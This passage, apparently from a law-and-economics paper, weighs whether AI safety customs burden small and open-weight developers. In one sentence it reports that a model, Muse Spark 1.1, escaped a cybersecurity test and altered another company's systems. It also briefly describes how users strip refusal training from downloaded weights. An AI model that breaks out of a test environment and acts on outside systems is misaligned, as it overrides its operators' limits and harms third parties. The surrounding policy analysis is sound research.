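An early example of the theory is the economist Oliver Williamson's 1968 analysis of the *Pennington* case, which involved an allegation that a large coal producer had induced the miners' union to drive up wages. In Williamson's analysis, as Salop and Scheffman summarise it, an industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for small producers than for the dominant ones, which relied more on machinery and less on labour. Suppose a small mine needs five hours of labour for each ton of coal and a large one needs one hour. A wage rise of $2 an hour then adds $10 a ton to the small mine's costs and $2 to the large one's, the same amounts as in the profitable version of the illustration.

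Hviid and Olczak (2015) point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that paying inflated wages would achieve nothing if rivals could easily hire other workers at the old rate. An industry-wide contract prevents rivals from doing so. In the AI case, courts, insurers or customers would have to prevent rivals from avoiding the extra cost, by insisting that they follow the safety custom.

### Costs that do not depend on sales

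The costs in the illustration rise with every unit sold, as the cost of running a filter on each request does. But the costs of writing a safety framework and testing a new model for dangerous capabilities are fixed. They are the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. They don't change what a lab spends to serve one more customer, so a lab that stays in business has no direct reason to raise its price or serve fewer people. A leading developer, which has to pay these costs too, therefore gains only if they make some rivals close or keep others from starting.

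Hviid and Olczak show that this can be enough. In their model, one firm can take an action that raises fixed costs for the whole industry, and any firm can avoid those costs by leaving. Suppose two identical developers face the same demand as before, each has a unit cost of 10, and each decides how much to sell. The price settles at 40, and each earns 900 before fixed costs. With fixed costs of 100, each keeps 800. A custom then raises fixed costs to 900 for both, which leaves nothing for either, and one of them closes. The survivor raises the price to 55, earns 2,025 before fixed costs and keeps 1,125. It is better off even though its fixed costs rose by as much as its rival's. It would still gain if its fixed costs rose by more than the rival's 800, as long as the increase was less than 1,125.

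Raising unit costs is typically unprofitable for a firm whose own costs rise as much as its rivals' do. Raising fixed costs can be profitable even then, because when there are few competitors, losing one adds so much to a firm's profit. Hviid and Olczak's sufficient condition is that each exit adds more to a remaining firm's profit than the one before it, which is true in most standard models of competition among a few firms. Even a slightly less efficient firm can drive out a more efficient one this way.

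If the firms are identical, it is not obvious why the rival should be the one to leave. Hviid and Olczak argue that a firm planning to leave would not have raised the costs, so the rival should infer that the firm that raised them means to stay. A leading developer has far more revenue than the forty-person lab, so the lab would probably be the one to leave even without this inference. But the lab may stay. If it has already paid part of the fixed cost and can't get the money back, it may prefer to continue at a loss for a time. Both firms might then compete less aggressively to cover their costs, which would also harm buyers.

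Fixed costs of this kind may affect new entrants most. A company deciding whether to train its first model can still avoid all of them by staying out of the market. If it does, there is no business closure to serve as evidence of their effect.

### Harm to rivals and power over price

A firm can raise its rivals' costs without gaining anything. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, therefore proposed that courts ask whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly increases competitors' costs and, if so, whether this allows the firm to raise its price above the competitive level. They were writing about contracts in which a firm gets its suppliers to refuse to deal with its competitors, or to charge them more, but both questions can be asked about a safety custom.

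The answer to the first question may be no because the increase is too small. Krattenmaker and Salop give the example of an input whose price doubles from $1 to $2 when the other inputs cost $1,000. The answer may also be no because rivals can avoid the increase, for example by buying cheap tests from an outside company.

It is harder to answer yes to the second question in AI, because several leading developers compete with one another, whereas the worked illustration has only one large firm. Suppose that a custom of extensive testing forces the forty-person lab to close. If OpenAI then raises its price, the lab's former customers can go to Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI gains little. Krattenmaker and Salop describe two situations in which such competition fails to keep prices down. The other firms may be unable to expand quickly without higher costs, for example because AI companies are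 short of computing capacity. Or so few firms may remain that they can keep prices up together, whether or not they discuss it.

If established firms keep prices low because high prices would attract newcomers, a safety custom that makes entry more expensive lets them charge more. Prices could therefore rise even if the small labs already in the market were too weak to affect them.

Krattenmaker and Salop expected few claims to pass both parts of their test. They would not hold a firm liable merely for making its rivals less efficient, partly because a firm rarely has a reason to do so unless it also gains power over price. A case against the leading developers would therefore have to show both that safety customs raise small labs' costs and that the leading developers gain power over price as a result.

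### Exceeding the law so that others must follow

A leading developer that wanted to impose a precaution on its rivals could lobby for a rule, but regulators know that companies exaggerate. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) describes a firm that supports its case for a rule by adopting the precaution before anyone requires it.

The model has two firms and a government that wants to maximise social welfare. A cleaner technology would prevent harm to others, but the government doesn't know whether it is cheap enough to be worth requiring. Both firms know the cost, and one of them, the efficient firm, can use the technology more cheaply than its rival. In the first period the efficient firm may adopt it voluntarily and give up some profit. The government observes this and decides whether to require the technology in the second period. If the government requires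 it, the efficient firm gains because its rival's costs rise by more than its own.

Voluntary adoption works as a signal under fairly strict conditions. The efficient firm has to profit from regulation even though regulation raises its own costs. Regulation has to be worthwhile for society if the technology is cheap but not if it is expensive. The government has to be doubtful enough that it wouldn't regulate without the signal. And the firm has to care enough about profits after regulation to accept lower profits before it.

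If future profits matter moderately, the firm adopts the technology only when it is cheap, so the government learns its true cost. If they matter a great deal, the firm sometimes adopts it even when it is expensive, to mislead the government. The government may then require a precaution that costs more than it is worth. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, the firm adopts the expensive technology only if the period after regulation counts for more than 1.65 times as much as the period before it.

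Denicolò also applies the model to a firm that has a market to itself and a competitor deciding whether to enter. The competitor can recover its entry cost only if the government does not require the cleaner technology. The established firm would rather pay for the technology and keep the market to itself than share the market without it. If the technology costs an eighth of the highest price any buyer would pay, the firm's profit is about 70 per cent higher with regulation and no competitor than with a competitor and no regulation.

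A court that treats a leading developer's practice as evidence of feasibility resembles Denicolò's government in some ways. But the government in the model also considers the second firm's higher costs. A jury might hear only that a successful company found the precaution affordable, and the smaller company would have to prove that its own costs were different. A court may therefore be easier to mislead than that government, even if the leading developer never meant to mislead anyone.

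The same motive can also have good effects. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) studies a regulator that can't commit to a standard in advance. Firms invest in cheaper ways to comply, and the regulator then revises the standard based on what they achieve. A firm has a reason to hold back, because its success would lead to a stricter rule. If it has competitors, it also has a reason to invest, because a stricter rule may hurt them more. In some cases this second incentive is strong enough that the regulator gets more clean technology than it would have by fixing its standard in advance.

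Negligence law resembles Puller's uncommitted regulator, since courts judge after the event and can expect more care once better methods exist. A leading developer that invents a cheap and reliable test for hacking ability may have to keep using it, but courts may expect the same of its rivals. The burden on rivals depends on whether they can use the invention. In Puller's model, some of what one firm learns may spill over to others and lower their costs too. A developer that wanted to burden its rivals would publicise how safe its models were and keep its testing methods secret. Releasing the tests for anyone to use would give away much of the advantage.

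Companies also exceed the law to persuade legislators that no new rule is needed. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation magazine, 2003), the economist Thomas Lyon contrasts the chemical industry's joint safety programme, which aimed to forestall regulation, with DuPont's promise to stop making chemicals that damage the ozone layer. DuPont was ahead of its competitors in developing substitutes, and its promise encouraged a stricter international rule. Lyon generally associates industry-wide action with avoiding regulation and action by a single firm with gaining an advantage over competitors.

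AI developers could use safety frameworks either to avoid regulation or to burden their rivals. Sixteen companies promised frameworks together at Seoul, which looks more like an attempt to avoid regulation, but one leading developer could still add a precaution that only it can afford. Denicolò suggests distinguishing the two motives by a firm's attitude to stricter rules. A firm trying to avoid regulation would most like to see no stricter rule at all, while one trying to burden its rivals may welcome the rule and even lobby for it. Support for regulation doesn't prove that a firm wants to burden its rivals, though, because a firm that sincerely wants safer models would support it too.

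### What the critics object to

*Exclusion and Efficiency*, Liebeler's 1987 reply to Krattenmaker and Salop, argued that their test would cover too much conduct. Prices and rivals' costs can both rise because a firm has improved its product, and nobody can tell what the competitive price would have been. Property rights also raise rivals' costs. Ford, for example, would save money if it could use General Motors' factories without permission. The law raises somebody's costs however it settles such claims, so Liebeler thought the question was whose costs it should raise.

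This objection is especially strong for safety. If the forty-person lab skips the filter, it saves money, but the owner of the bottling plant is more likely to lose his equipment. A custom that requires the filter raises the lab's costs by making it pay to reduce a risk it had left to others. An economist who counted only the lab's higher costs and its customers' higher prices would leave out the lower risk to others, which is the reason for the precaution.

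Another critic, Boudreaux, argued in *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock* (1990) that the theory neglects how rivals can defend themselves. If one firm tries to buy exclusive rights to a cheap input, the suppliers have a strong incentive to tell its competitors, who can then bid too. He also doubted that courts could tell harmful strategies from beneficial ones better than investors whose own money is at stake.

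The first of these arguments is weaker here, because a safety custom doesn't depend on any supplier's cooperation. Small developers can still defend themselves, for example by sharing the cost of tests. Boudreaux also argues that competition through quality or advertising can hurt rivals only if customers like the result. That doesn't apply to a precaution that mainly protects strangers. Customers who would not choose to pay extra for it may have to pay anyway once it becomes customary.

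The most informative criticism comes from one of the theory's inventors. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, Scheffman and Higgins still consider the logic sound but think the theory raises suspicion far too often, because ordinary competition also hurts rivals and the theory gives little guidance on how to tell it from exclusion. They found no convincing evidence that anticompetitive cost-raising had been a significant problem historically, except where firms used the government to exclude competitors or raise their costs. They find this striking because victims usually know that their costs have gone up and complain loudly. Judge Frank Easterbrook went further and recommended leaving the theory "to the academy" for the foreseeable future, which Scheffman and Higgins thought too sceptical.

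Scheffman's work on the theory began at the Federal Trade Commission in 1980 with a case against the major oil companies, which were accused of squeezing independent petrol sellers by buying too much crude oil and driving up its price. In internal documents, the companies worried repeatedly about the independents and hinted at ways to shut them out. But the independents were gaining market share, largely because the majors were selling them more and more surplus petrol. Scheffman concluded that an investigator should check the basic facts before building a theory on them. An email in which an AI executive hoped that safety rules would drive small labs out of business would likewise be weak evidence of harm if those labs were growing quickly.

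Scheffman and Higgins wanted more attention paid to cases in which a dominant firm or a colluding group misuses legal or governmental processes to exclude competitors. It is hard to say whether a safety custom belongs among these cases. Judges and juries would enforce it with the power of the state, but the leading developer may only have published a policy that someone else's expert witness later cited.

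A precaution might still be worth having even if a leading developer profits from the burden it places on rivals. In the illustration, the custom that costs the large developer 2 per unit raises its profit by 124.5. The small developers' profits fall by about 109, and buyers lose about 204 through higher prices and fewer purchases, for a net loss of about 188. Society is better off if the custom prevents more than 188 of harm to outsiders, such as the plant's owner, and worse off if it prevents less, but the large developer gains the same amount either way.

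The version that adds 6 to the large developer's unit cost has a net cost of about 434. If it prevented 1,000 in harm, it would be well worth adopting, but the large developer would lose money on it and have a reason to resist.

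## What safety frameworks cost smaller developers

A safety custom puts a small developer at a disadvantage mainly through expenses that do not shrink with the size of the business. Developers rarely publish what they spend on each part of a safety framework, so it is hard to tell how much of it consists of such expenses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), for example, models how a leading lab divides its computing power, but its 5 per cent share for safety research is an assumption. Most available prices are for similar work done for other purposes.

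| Item | What mainly determines the cost |
|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Number of models and versions tested |
| Red-teaming | Number of models and changes to their safeguards |
| Security for model weights | Mostly fixed |
| Monitoring | Fixed cost to build, then grows with use |
| Outside audit | Number of models for a basic audit, size of the company for a deeper one |
| Documentation and legal staff | Mostly fixed, with some extra work for each model |

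### Testing and attacking the model

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) has the most detailed recent prices for testing. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project, spent about $40,000, or $4,400 per model, running nine models through nine sets of tasks, such as coding and web browsing. Single runs are unreliable, and running every test eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. The forty-person lab in the bottling-plant case could probably pay that.

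These tests measure general ability, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities may also need human participants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes an exercise in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help. Recruiting and supervising the novices costs about the same whichever company trained the model. The researcher Ben Cottier guesses in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and promptly would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

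Red-teaming means having people try to defeat a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on one such exercise. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) cites a market rate of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants. At that rate, the same work would cost about $440,000. Anthropic offered prizes instead of hourly pay, so its bill was probably different. A lab would have to repeat at least some of the work whenever it changed its safeguards.

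### Guarding the weights and watching the users

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so a lab with a single model needs much the same locks, access controls and security staff as a company with several. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading companies, and that stolen weights can be used without the safeguards on the public service. The cost of protection depends heavily on which attackers the developer expects. A small lab can rent computers from a cloud company with strong security, but it still has to control its own employees' access.

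Monitoring is the cost that most clearly grows with use. Developers run classifiers, which are models that check requests or answers and block dangerous ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company's classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models. Sharma and colleagues had earlier reported an overhead of 23.7 per cent for a similar system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a more efficient design, which first uses a simple check on the model's internal activity and then a more expensive set of classifiers.

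A 5 per cent overhead is the same proportion for a small lab as for a large one, but the staff and software behind it take up a larger share of a small lab's resources. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that continuous auditing, which relies on similar automated monitoring, needs upfront investment, constant engineering work and specialist skills.

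### Auditors, documents and lawyers

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of outside audit. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing one system and reading a limited amount of internal material. The second level takes months and includes staff interviews, extensive internal documents and deeper access to the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for all developers within about a year of the state of the art, and the second for the most advanced companies.

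At Rinehart's consultancy rate, a basic audit by four auditors working for six weeks would cost about $142,000. Eight auditors working for six months would cost about $1.2 million. The numbers of auditors are invented, and people qualified to audit frontier models may charge much more. A small lab has one advantage, because a basic audit usually shows little about a company as a whole but can show much more about one that does little besides develop the audited system. However, the findings go out of date quickly, so a lab that releases new systems often would have to pay for repeated audits.

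The best official figure for documentation costs comes from a federal reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The department estimated 5,000 hours a year in total for at most 15 companies, which Rinehart converts to 333 hours each. That comes to about $34,000 a year per company at $100.61 an hour, the lawyer's wage that California's economists used for a different rule. Industry groups called the department's estimate far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Estimates for the EU's AI Act are also rough. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000, or up to 17 per cent of development costs, for some of the systems the Act covers.

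Small firms may also pay more for each hour of work. California's economists priced a 120-hour privacy assessment at $6,768, assuming a company's own staff would do it. Rinehart calculates that a business hiring consultants would pay $17,760. A full-time lawyer at the Californian wage costs about $209,000 a year before benefits, and a lab with one model may not have enough work to justify the hire.

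### The effect of scale

Suppose a complete safety programme costs $50 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion annualised. The programme would take about 0.07 per cent of that, compared with half the revenue of a company with annual revenue of $100 million.

The comparison shows how strong the effect of scale can be, but it exaggerates the likely difference, because the smaller company would have fewer models to test and fewer users to monitor. A more realistic calculation separates the three kinds of cost. Let F be the fixed cost, n the number of models, m the cost of testing each model, R the revenue, and u the share of revenue spent on monitoring. The programme then takes this share of revenue:

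(F + n × m) / R + u

Suppose, again using invented figures, F is $4 million, m is $1 million, and monitoring takes 2.5 per cent of revenue. Monitoring would take that share if it added 5 per cent to the cost of running the models, and running them took half of revenue.

| | Revenue | Models | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | $67 billion | 10 | $1.7 billion | 2.5% |
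| Smaller developer | $100 million | 2 | $8.5 million | 8.5% |
| Very small developer | $10 million | 1 | $5.25 million | 52.5% |

The leading developer spends about 200 times as much as the company earning $100 million, almost all of it on monitoring, but this is a much smaller share of its revenue. A custom of filtering requests would therefore burden hosted developers fairly evenly, while extensive testing, documentation and audits would mostly burden the small ones if they became customary.

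Some proposals avoid the problem by asking developers to devote a share of their resources to safety. Gan cites a 2024 article by Bengio and colleagues that called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 per cent of the computing power it had then secured. Such a custom would take the same proportion from every developer. But the owner of the bottling plant would want to know which tests the lab had run, and a lab that had spent a third of a small budget on safety might still not have run the relevant one.

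### Whether courts would adjust for size

A small developer whose revenue falls below the thresholds in the new state laws is still subject to negligence law. A court could expect less of it, though, either because its model creates less risk or because it has less money.

Hand's formula allows for the first reason. Suppose a test costs $2 million a year and prevents an average of two cents of harm per user. It prevents $10 million of harm for a developer with 500 million users, so omitting it is negligent. For a lab with a million users, it prevents only $20,000, so the lab may omit it. The fixed cost that looks unfair as a share of a small lab's revenue is also a reason not to require the lab to take the precaution.

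This defence fails if the danger does not depend on the number of users. One criminal was enough to wreck the bottling plant, and criminals may choose the lab with the weakest safeguards. A cheap model is also not necessarily harmless. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in a proposed Californian law. The paper favours regulating companies above a certain size, partly because the greatest new risks are likely to come from the few firms that spend the most. Company size is a sensible way to decide whom a regulator should watch, but a jury has less need of such a proxy because it already knows which model caused the damage.

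A lack of money is a weaker defence. American courts do not usually lower the standard of care for poor defendants, because a victim's protection would then depend on who injured him. Courts have made partial exceptions. In *Hall v. Hilbun* (1985), Mississippi's highest court held doctors to a national standard of competence but took account of the facilities and equipment available to them. *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), an Australian appeal to the Privy Council in London, concerned a landowner who failed to put out a tree fire started by lightning before it spread to his neighbours. The judges held him liable but said the law should expect less of an occupier with modest means.

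Neither exception helps the forty-person lab much, because the lab chose to release its model, while a rural doctor has to treat the patient who arrives and the landowner did not start the fire. If the lab could not afford the tests, it could have released a less capable model or offered the model only to customers it knew, and a jury may well decide that it should have. The lab would have a better argument under Hand's formula if it could show that the test would have cost it more than the harm avoided. Courts are therefore likely to adjust the required care to the risk, perhaps to the actual cost of a precaution, and only rarely to the developer's ability to pay.

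### Evidence from other industries

Some evidence suggests that rules can shift business from small firms to large ones. In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1987) compared the effects of American workplace-safety and environmental rules on wages and profits across manufacturing industries in the 1970s. They separated the direct cost of a rule from the advantage a firm gains when the rule hurts its competitors more, either because compliance costs them more or because inspectors enforce the rule more strictly against them. They concluded that this advantage was substantial and tended to favour large, unionised firms in the older industrial states over smaller, non-union firms and those in the South.

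The first mechanism applies to an AI safety custom, because the forty-person lab would pay more per customer for the same test. The second may favor small labs. Plaintiffs' lawyers prefer defendants who can pay, and the AI suits brought so far have mostly named OpenAI, Character.AI and Google, so a small lab with few assets may escape a custom that its larger competitors have to follow. Negligence courts also act only after someone is hurt, whereas regulators inspect factories beforehand.

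The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15 per cent. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent, with Google and Facebook accounting for much of the increase. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, although the effect on advertising suppliers lasted.

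This is perhaps the closest parallel to a custom, because the small suppliers lost business through their customers' caution as well as any costs of their own. A bank choosing an AI model might drop a small lab because it feels safer with a famous one, without checking either company's tests. But the websites faced a fixed deadline and large fines. A custom develops gradually and has no penalty until someone sues, so its effect would probably be slower, weaker and harder to detect.

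*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect on new products. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019, it estimated that the regulation led about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the entry of new ones. An app developer with almost no revenue will often give up rather than deal with a new legal duty. The same could be true of hobbyists and very small AI labs, if they know about the custom at all. However, the regulation applied to small developers from the start, whereas the American AI statutes leave them out. A lawyer would have to explain why an uncodified custom might still matter. None of these studies shows that the firms that gained planned the result.

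### Why the burden may be smaller than it looks

Frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds, so a lab whose models stay well below those thresholds could follow a leading developer's framework and do little beyond the initial tests. The leading developers also reach each new danger first, so they pay to work out how to test for it. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI companies do too little safety research because the costs are fixed and come early, while competitors share the benefits. This underinvestment is bad for safety, but competitors can cheaply use the research that does get done.

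A later entrant can copy published methods and use free tools. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier with open weights that reports whether a request is safe and which kind of policy it may violate. A lab can use it instead of building its own, but would still need to check that it detects the dangers the lab's model creates. Testing a given level of ability may also become cheaper. Cottier finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. A lab that matches last year's best model could run last year's automated tests for a ninth of the original price or less. Tests that depend on human participants would not become cheaper in this way.

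A clear custom can also save money, because uncertainty leads cautious developers to buy more protection than they need. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, say that specific rules give developers more certainty than broad principles. They still recommend starting with principles for frontier AI, partly because they assume that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty, but they concede that a more rule-based approach might be better if those developers cannot. A forty-person lab is much less able to cope than a large developer. Kierans and colleagues add that aviation's strict documentation rules helped innovation by making liability more predictable. In the nuclear research they cite, good records could also reduce liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. These benefits depend on a precise custom, and the current frameworks are mostly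 imprecise.

The largest doubt is whether safety costs matter beside the cost of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), so even a $50 million safety programme would add less than 2 per cent to that. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. A company that cannot raise money on this scale will not compete at the frontier, whatever safety custom requires.

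That argument is convincing for a company trying to build the world's most capable model, but much less so for one that trains a small model or adapts an existing one, because its computing bill may be modest. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes evaluation as a negligible expense for a model that costs $50 million to $100 million to train, but notes that for small models it can become the largest computing expense if developers test every saved version. The labs most exposed to an expensive safety custom are therefore those that can build a fairly capable model cheaply. These labs may never rival the leading developers' best models, but they can still limit what those developers charge for everyday work.

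## Why open-weight developers cannot meet some safeguards built for hosted models

Suppose the forty-person lab in the bottling-plant case had published its model's weights instead of hosting the model. A criminal downloads the weights, removes the model's refusals and has it write the worm. The plant's expert testifies that a large lab would have noticed the suspicious requests and closed the criminal's account. But the lab never saw the requests, and the criminal had no account with it. More money would not have helped, because a company as rich as OpenAI or Meta would be in the same position if it published a model's weights.

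### Which safeguards survive

| Safeguard | Hosted model | After anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developer can strengthen it at any time | Stays in the original copy, but users can remove it |
| Input and output filters | Developer runs them on every request | Work only if the person running the copy keeps them on |
| Usage monitoring | Developer can log requests and look for patterns | Impossible for copies on other people's computers |
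| Account bans | Developer can cut off a user | Impossible for the same copies |
| Staged access | Developer can widen or narrow access | Possible only before publication |
| Withdrawal of the model | Developer can switch it off | Impossible once copies circulate |
| Protection of weights against theft | Necessary as long as the model is in use | Pointless for that model |

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so every downloaded copy starts with them, but users can train them away. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that this sometimes takes only minutes. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the AI company Thinking Machines decided to publish two models in 2026. It cites researchers who have bypassed refusals with specially optimised text, and removed them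 by altering a single direction in a model's internal activity.

Users can also weaken refusals by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which a small amount of apparently harmless retraining had this effect, and standard tests often missed it. Attempts to build refusals that users cannot remove have not yet succeeded, according to Ramakrishnan, and it is unclear whether they ever will. Hosted models have weaknesses too, and the UK's AI Security Institute has found some in every system it has tested, but a host that discovers an attack can respond to it.

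Filters are separate from the weights, so an open-weight developer can publish one alongside its model. OpenAI has also turned its open-weight model, gpt-oss, into safety classifiers that anyone can use. But a criminal who runs a model at home will leave the filter out. A cloud company that offers the same model can filter and monitor its customers' requests and ban customers. These safeguards depend on the cloud company instead of the developer, so a custom could reasonably apply to that company. AI Frontiers describes safety more broadly as a shared task, in which banks can block suspicious payments and suppliers can control the materials for dangerous weapons.

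Licence terms are a poor substitute for account bans. The developer of a closed model can suspend a user such as China's People's Liberation Army. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues report allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway.

Open-weight developers cannot withdraw a model once they release it, which matters for accidents as well as crimes. If a hosted chatbot starts encouraging vulnerable users to harm themselves, its developer can retrain it for everyone. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Websites that distribute models can stop offering the old version, which makes it harder to find but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

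Before publishing a model's weights, a lab can stage access by letting a few trusted organisations use the model on its servers, and then the public. It has to protect the weights from theft during this period. Once the weights are public, that protection serves no purpose, so an expert could not sensibly call a lab careless for lacking it, even though most safety frameworks include it.

### The argument about closed practice

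In its August 2025 commentary, AI Frontiers argued that open developers work in an inherently unfavourable legal environment. Legislators, agencies and courts interpret reasonable care very differently, and the available guidance consists of disputed frameworks and customs that come mainly from closed-source practice. Unlike closed developers, open developers do not control their models and so cannot adapt to these expectations. They therefore face uncertain liability with no clear way to comply, and may decide not to publish capable models.

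According to the commentary, companies were converging on keeping frontier models closed and releasing less advanced ones openly. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than closed models such as GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested it might keep its most advanced future models closed. But both companies publicly cited uncertainty about the risks, and neither decision is evidence that they feared being judged against an industry custom in negligence law. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to MacCarthy.

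Some safeguards do require control over the model, but a court would not necessarily find the forty-person lab negligent for failing to monitor users it could not see. The lab could argue that publishing weights is a different practice from running a hosted service, and that no reasonable open-weight developer could take the precaution the expert describes.

The plant's lawyer can reasonably answer that the lab made monitoring impossible by choosing to publish the weights. If having less control increases the risk, reasonable care may require more testing before release, or no release at all. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can apply to the decision to release a model as well as to the precautions around it. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British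 case about a woman struck by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that cricket should not be played on a ground where it is too dangerous, but the cricket club won because the risk was very small.

Hosted developers' practice would then be evidence that the lab had a safer way to offer the same model, which is a more basic objection than the lack of a filter.

*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) also rejects special treatment for open developers. Atkinson, a former lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models, supports openness in principle but finds no reason to believe that open AI benefits society more than closed AI. Atkinson therefore argues that openness should not excuse negligence, copyright infringement or other harms, which is consistent with Choi's comparison to the abandoned immunity for charities. But the same legal standard can require different precautions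 from different developers, so a duty of reasonable care does not necessarily require all of them to monitor accounts.

Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a badly configured cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy argues that Meta should test the open version just as rigorously, and should include safeguards even though users can remove them. This argument is convincing for accidents and for the many users who never modify a model, but less so for the criminal in the bottling-plant case. If the criminal would have removed refusal training within minutes anyway, the lab's omission of it probably did not cause the damage.

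Publishing weights may even help a developer in court. The plant's owner has to prove which model the criminal used. If the developer hosts the model, its logs might show this, but a developer that publishes weights has no logs of what people do with their copies. Ramakrishnan warns that this gives developers a perverse reason to choose the riskier form of release. The advantage is limited, because judges often accept weaker proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless.

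The plant's owner may also be unable to bring a product liability claim. Product liability covers commercial sales and distribution, so it almost certainly does not apply to weights that a developer gives away without a commercial motive. Negligence does apply, so custom matters more in such a case.

Some critics suspect that closed developers encourage these legal difficulties. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that these companies stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open weights. However, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic opposes a blanket ban. The difference in control would exist even if no closed developer benefited from it.

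### Weighing the decision to publish

Hand's formula can be applied to publication itself by treating hosting as the precaution. Suppose that hosting the model leaves a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an attack that does $60 million of damage, and that publishing the weights raises this to 4 in 100. Hosting then prevents

3/100 × $60 million = $1.8 million a year

The burden of hosting is whatever people lose because they cannot download the model. Suppose the lab would lose $500,000 a year in consulting work. If a court counted only that loss, publishing would be negligent. But 2,000 hospitals, researchers and small companies might each lose $1,000 a year because they could not adapt the model or keep sensitive data on their own computers. Their $2 million in losses would bring the total burden to $2.5 million, so publishing would be reasonable.

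None of those 2,000 users has to be the lab's customer. Ramakrishnan considers such benefits to outsiders a major reason to judge AI developers by negligence instead of strict liability. Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm to strangers without crediting it for benefits to them. Some of these benefits improve safety, since researchers who study how a model works internally generally need its weights. Microsoft (2026) concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

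The lab would still have to persuade a jury. Under California's standard instruction, jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted, and the instruction does not mention social benefits. The users who save $1,000 are scattered and may not know about the lawsuit, while the plant's owner can show the jury photographs of wrecked equipment.

Even if publishing the model is reasonable, the lab may be negligent for omitting a cheaper precaution. If filtering its training data would cost $400,000 a year and halve the added risk, preventing $900,000 of expected damage, the lab should filter the data and publish the model.

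If criminals can already download a similar model, publishing another might raise the yearly chance of an attack by only 1 in 200, which is $300,000 of expected damage. But ordinary users can download the existing model too. If a second one is worth only $50 a year to each of the 2,000 users, their benefit falls to $100,000. Publishing is still reasonable, but only because of the lab's own $500,000 benefit. A lab that argues its model adds little danger should therefore expect the plant's lawyer to ask how much benefit it adds.

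All these figures are invented, and the real chance of an attack might be impossible to estimate with any confidence. AI Frontiers argues that regulators should consider how confident they can be in an estimate, as well as the probability and size of the harm, and should not restrict open models on the basis of speculative projections. Özcan and colleagues reply that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that open release is safe, because models are improving quickly and developers cannot recall them. A host that underestimates a risk can correct its mistake after the first attack, but an open developer cannot, and the added risk may continue for years, even if the lab closes.

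### What a custom for open weights could contain

Özcan and colleagues pointed out in mid-2025 that, without shared standards for publishing weights, one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Since then, some developers have described tests suited to open weights. Thinking Machines did so in detail for its decision to publish Inkling and Inkling-Small.

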